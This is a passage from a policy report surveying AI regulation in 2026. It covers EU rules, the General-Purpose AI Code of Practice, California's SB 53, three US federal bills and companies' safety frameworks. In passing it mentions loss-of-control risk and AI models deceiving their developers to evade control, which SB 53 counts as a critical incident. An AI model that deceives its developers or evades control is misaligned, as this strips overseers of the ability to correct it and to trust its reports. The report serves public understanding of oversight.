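The EU has moved faster on a visible harm. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the Omnibus prohibits AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or depictions of child sexual abuse. The prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026, about 11 months after Grok flooded X with sexualised images.

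Separate duties apply to general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce *systemic risks* (risks of large-scale harm) and report serious incidents. The negotiators did not postpone these duties, and the EU's AI Office could enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website that described the deal in May.

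The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary. Its safety chapter covers a model's whole life, from evaluations during training to monitoring after release, which can include users' feedback and access for independent researchers. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, but they could easily leave out a gradual loss of professional skill, since no single model causes it.

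### American laws and bills

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must regularly send the state a summary of how they have assessed catastrophic risks from internal use, so the law covers this earliest stage as well as release. After release, they must report *critical safety incidents*, usually within 15 days. New York and Illinois have passed laws on the same subjects, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

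The California and New York laws define catastrophic risk in a way that excludes nearly all slow harms. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the risk must involve death, injury or property damage from a "single incident". Small losses spread over millions of people therefore do not count, however large the total. The laws do treat some cases of a model deceiving its developer to evade control as critical incidents, even if nobody is hurt, so they can produce early evidence about loss of control but not about dependence.

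Three bills in Congress would go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would leave testing to independent organisations. The version of FRONTIER that Trahan and a Republican colleague introduced in July also covered incident reports and let the government suspend a model's development, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think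 tank.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. It could also require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight of AI research. After release, developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could have relied on such a rule, but trainees who never learned their trade could not, because the model did nothing to them that could be called an attack or an accident.

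SAFE would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its other measures, including inspections, would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI will replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, the inspections would start after the time when they are most needed.

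*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would also regulate the early stages. The law has five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and limits on the pace of frontier AI as a whole. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model each time they began to train it or use it internally.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Stages it covers |
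|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Main duties start in December 2027 | Pre-release testing, first months of use and deep integration, for listed uses |
| EU rules and code for general-purpose models | In force, though signing the code is voluntary | All stages in principle, with most detail on training, testing and release |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Internal use, release, and sudden incidents afterwards |
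| MONITOR Act | Bill | Pre-release testing |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Pre-release testing (the July version also covered development and incidents) |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Training, internal use, pre-release testing, and liability after release |

None of the rules already in force requires a developer to release a model in steps. Only the EU's rules for high-risk AI place direct duties on the organisations that integrate AI deeply, and the EU has postponed them.

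### What developers promise to look for

Much of this regulation relies on documents that developers write themselves. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in American states and abroad, on requiring developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. These frameworks typically name a few dangerous capabilities, explain how the company will test for them, and list the safeguards it will add if a model has them.

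Companies' safety frameworks are weakest on dangers that nobody has identified yet. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by the French non-profit SaferAI, graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older industries. The overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52%. These scores don't measure how well companies find new risks after release. But almost all the companies lacked a systematic way to identify unknown risks, which matters after release because a harm that first appears when millions of people use a model is usually one its developer had not listed.

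The grades apply to what companies had written down a year ago, and Anthropic alone issued three new versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between late April and early July 2026. Practice may also be better or worse than the written policies. OpenAI's replay studies and Anthropic's research on disempowerment, for example, both looked for harm in records of real use. But a company can do such research without committing to it. It can stop when money is short, and it need not say in advance what result would make it withdraw a model.
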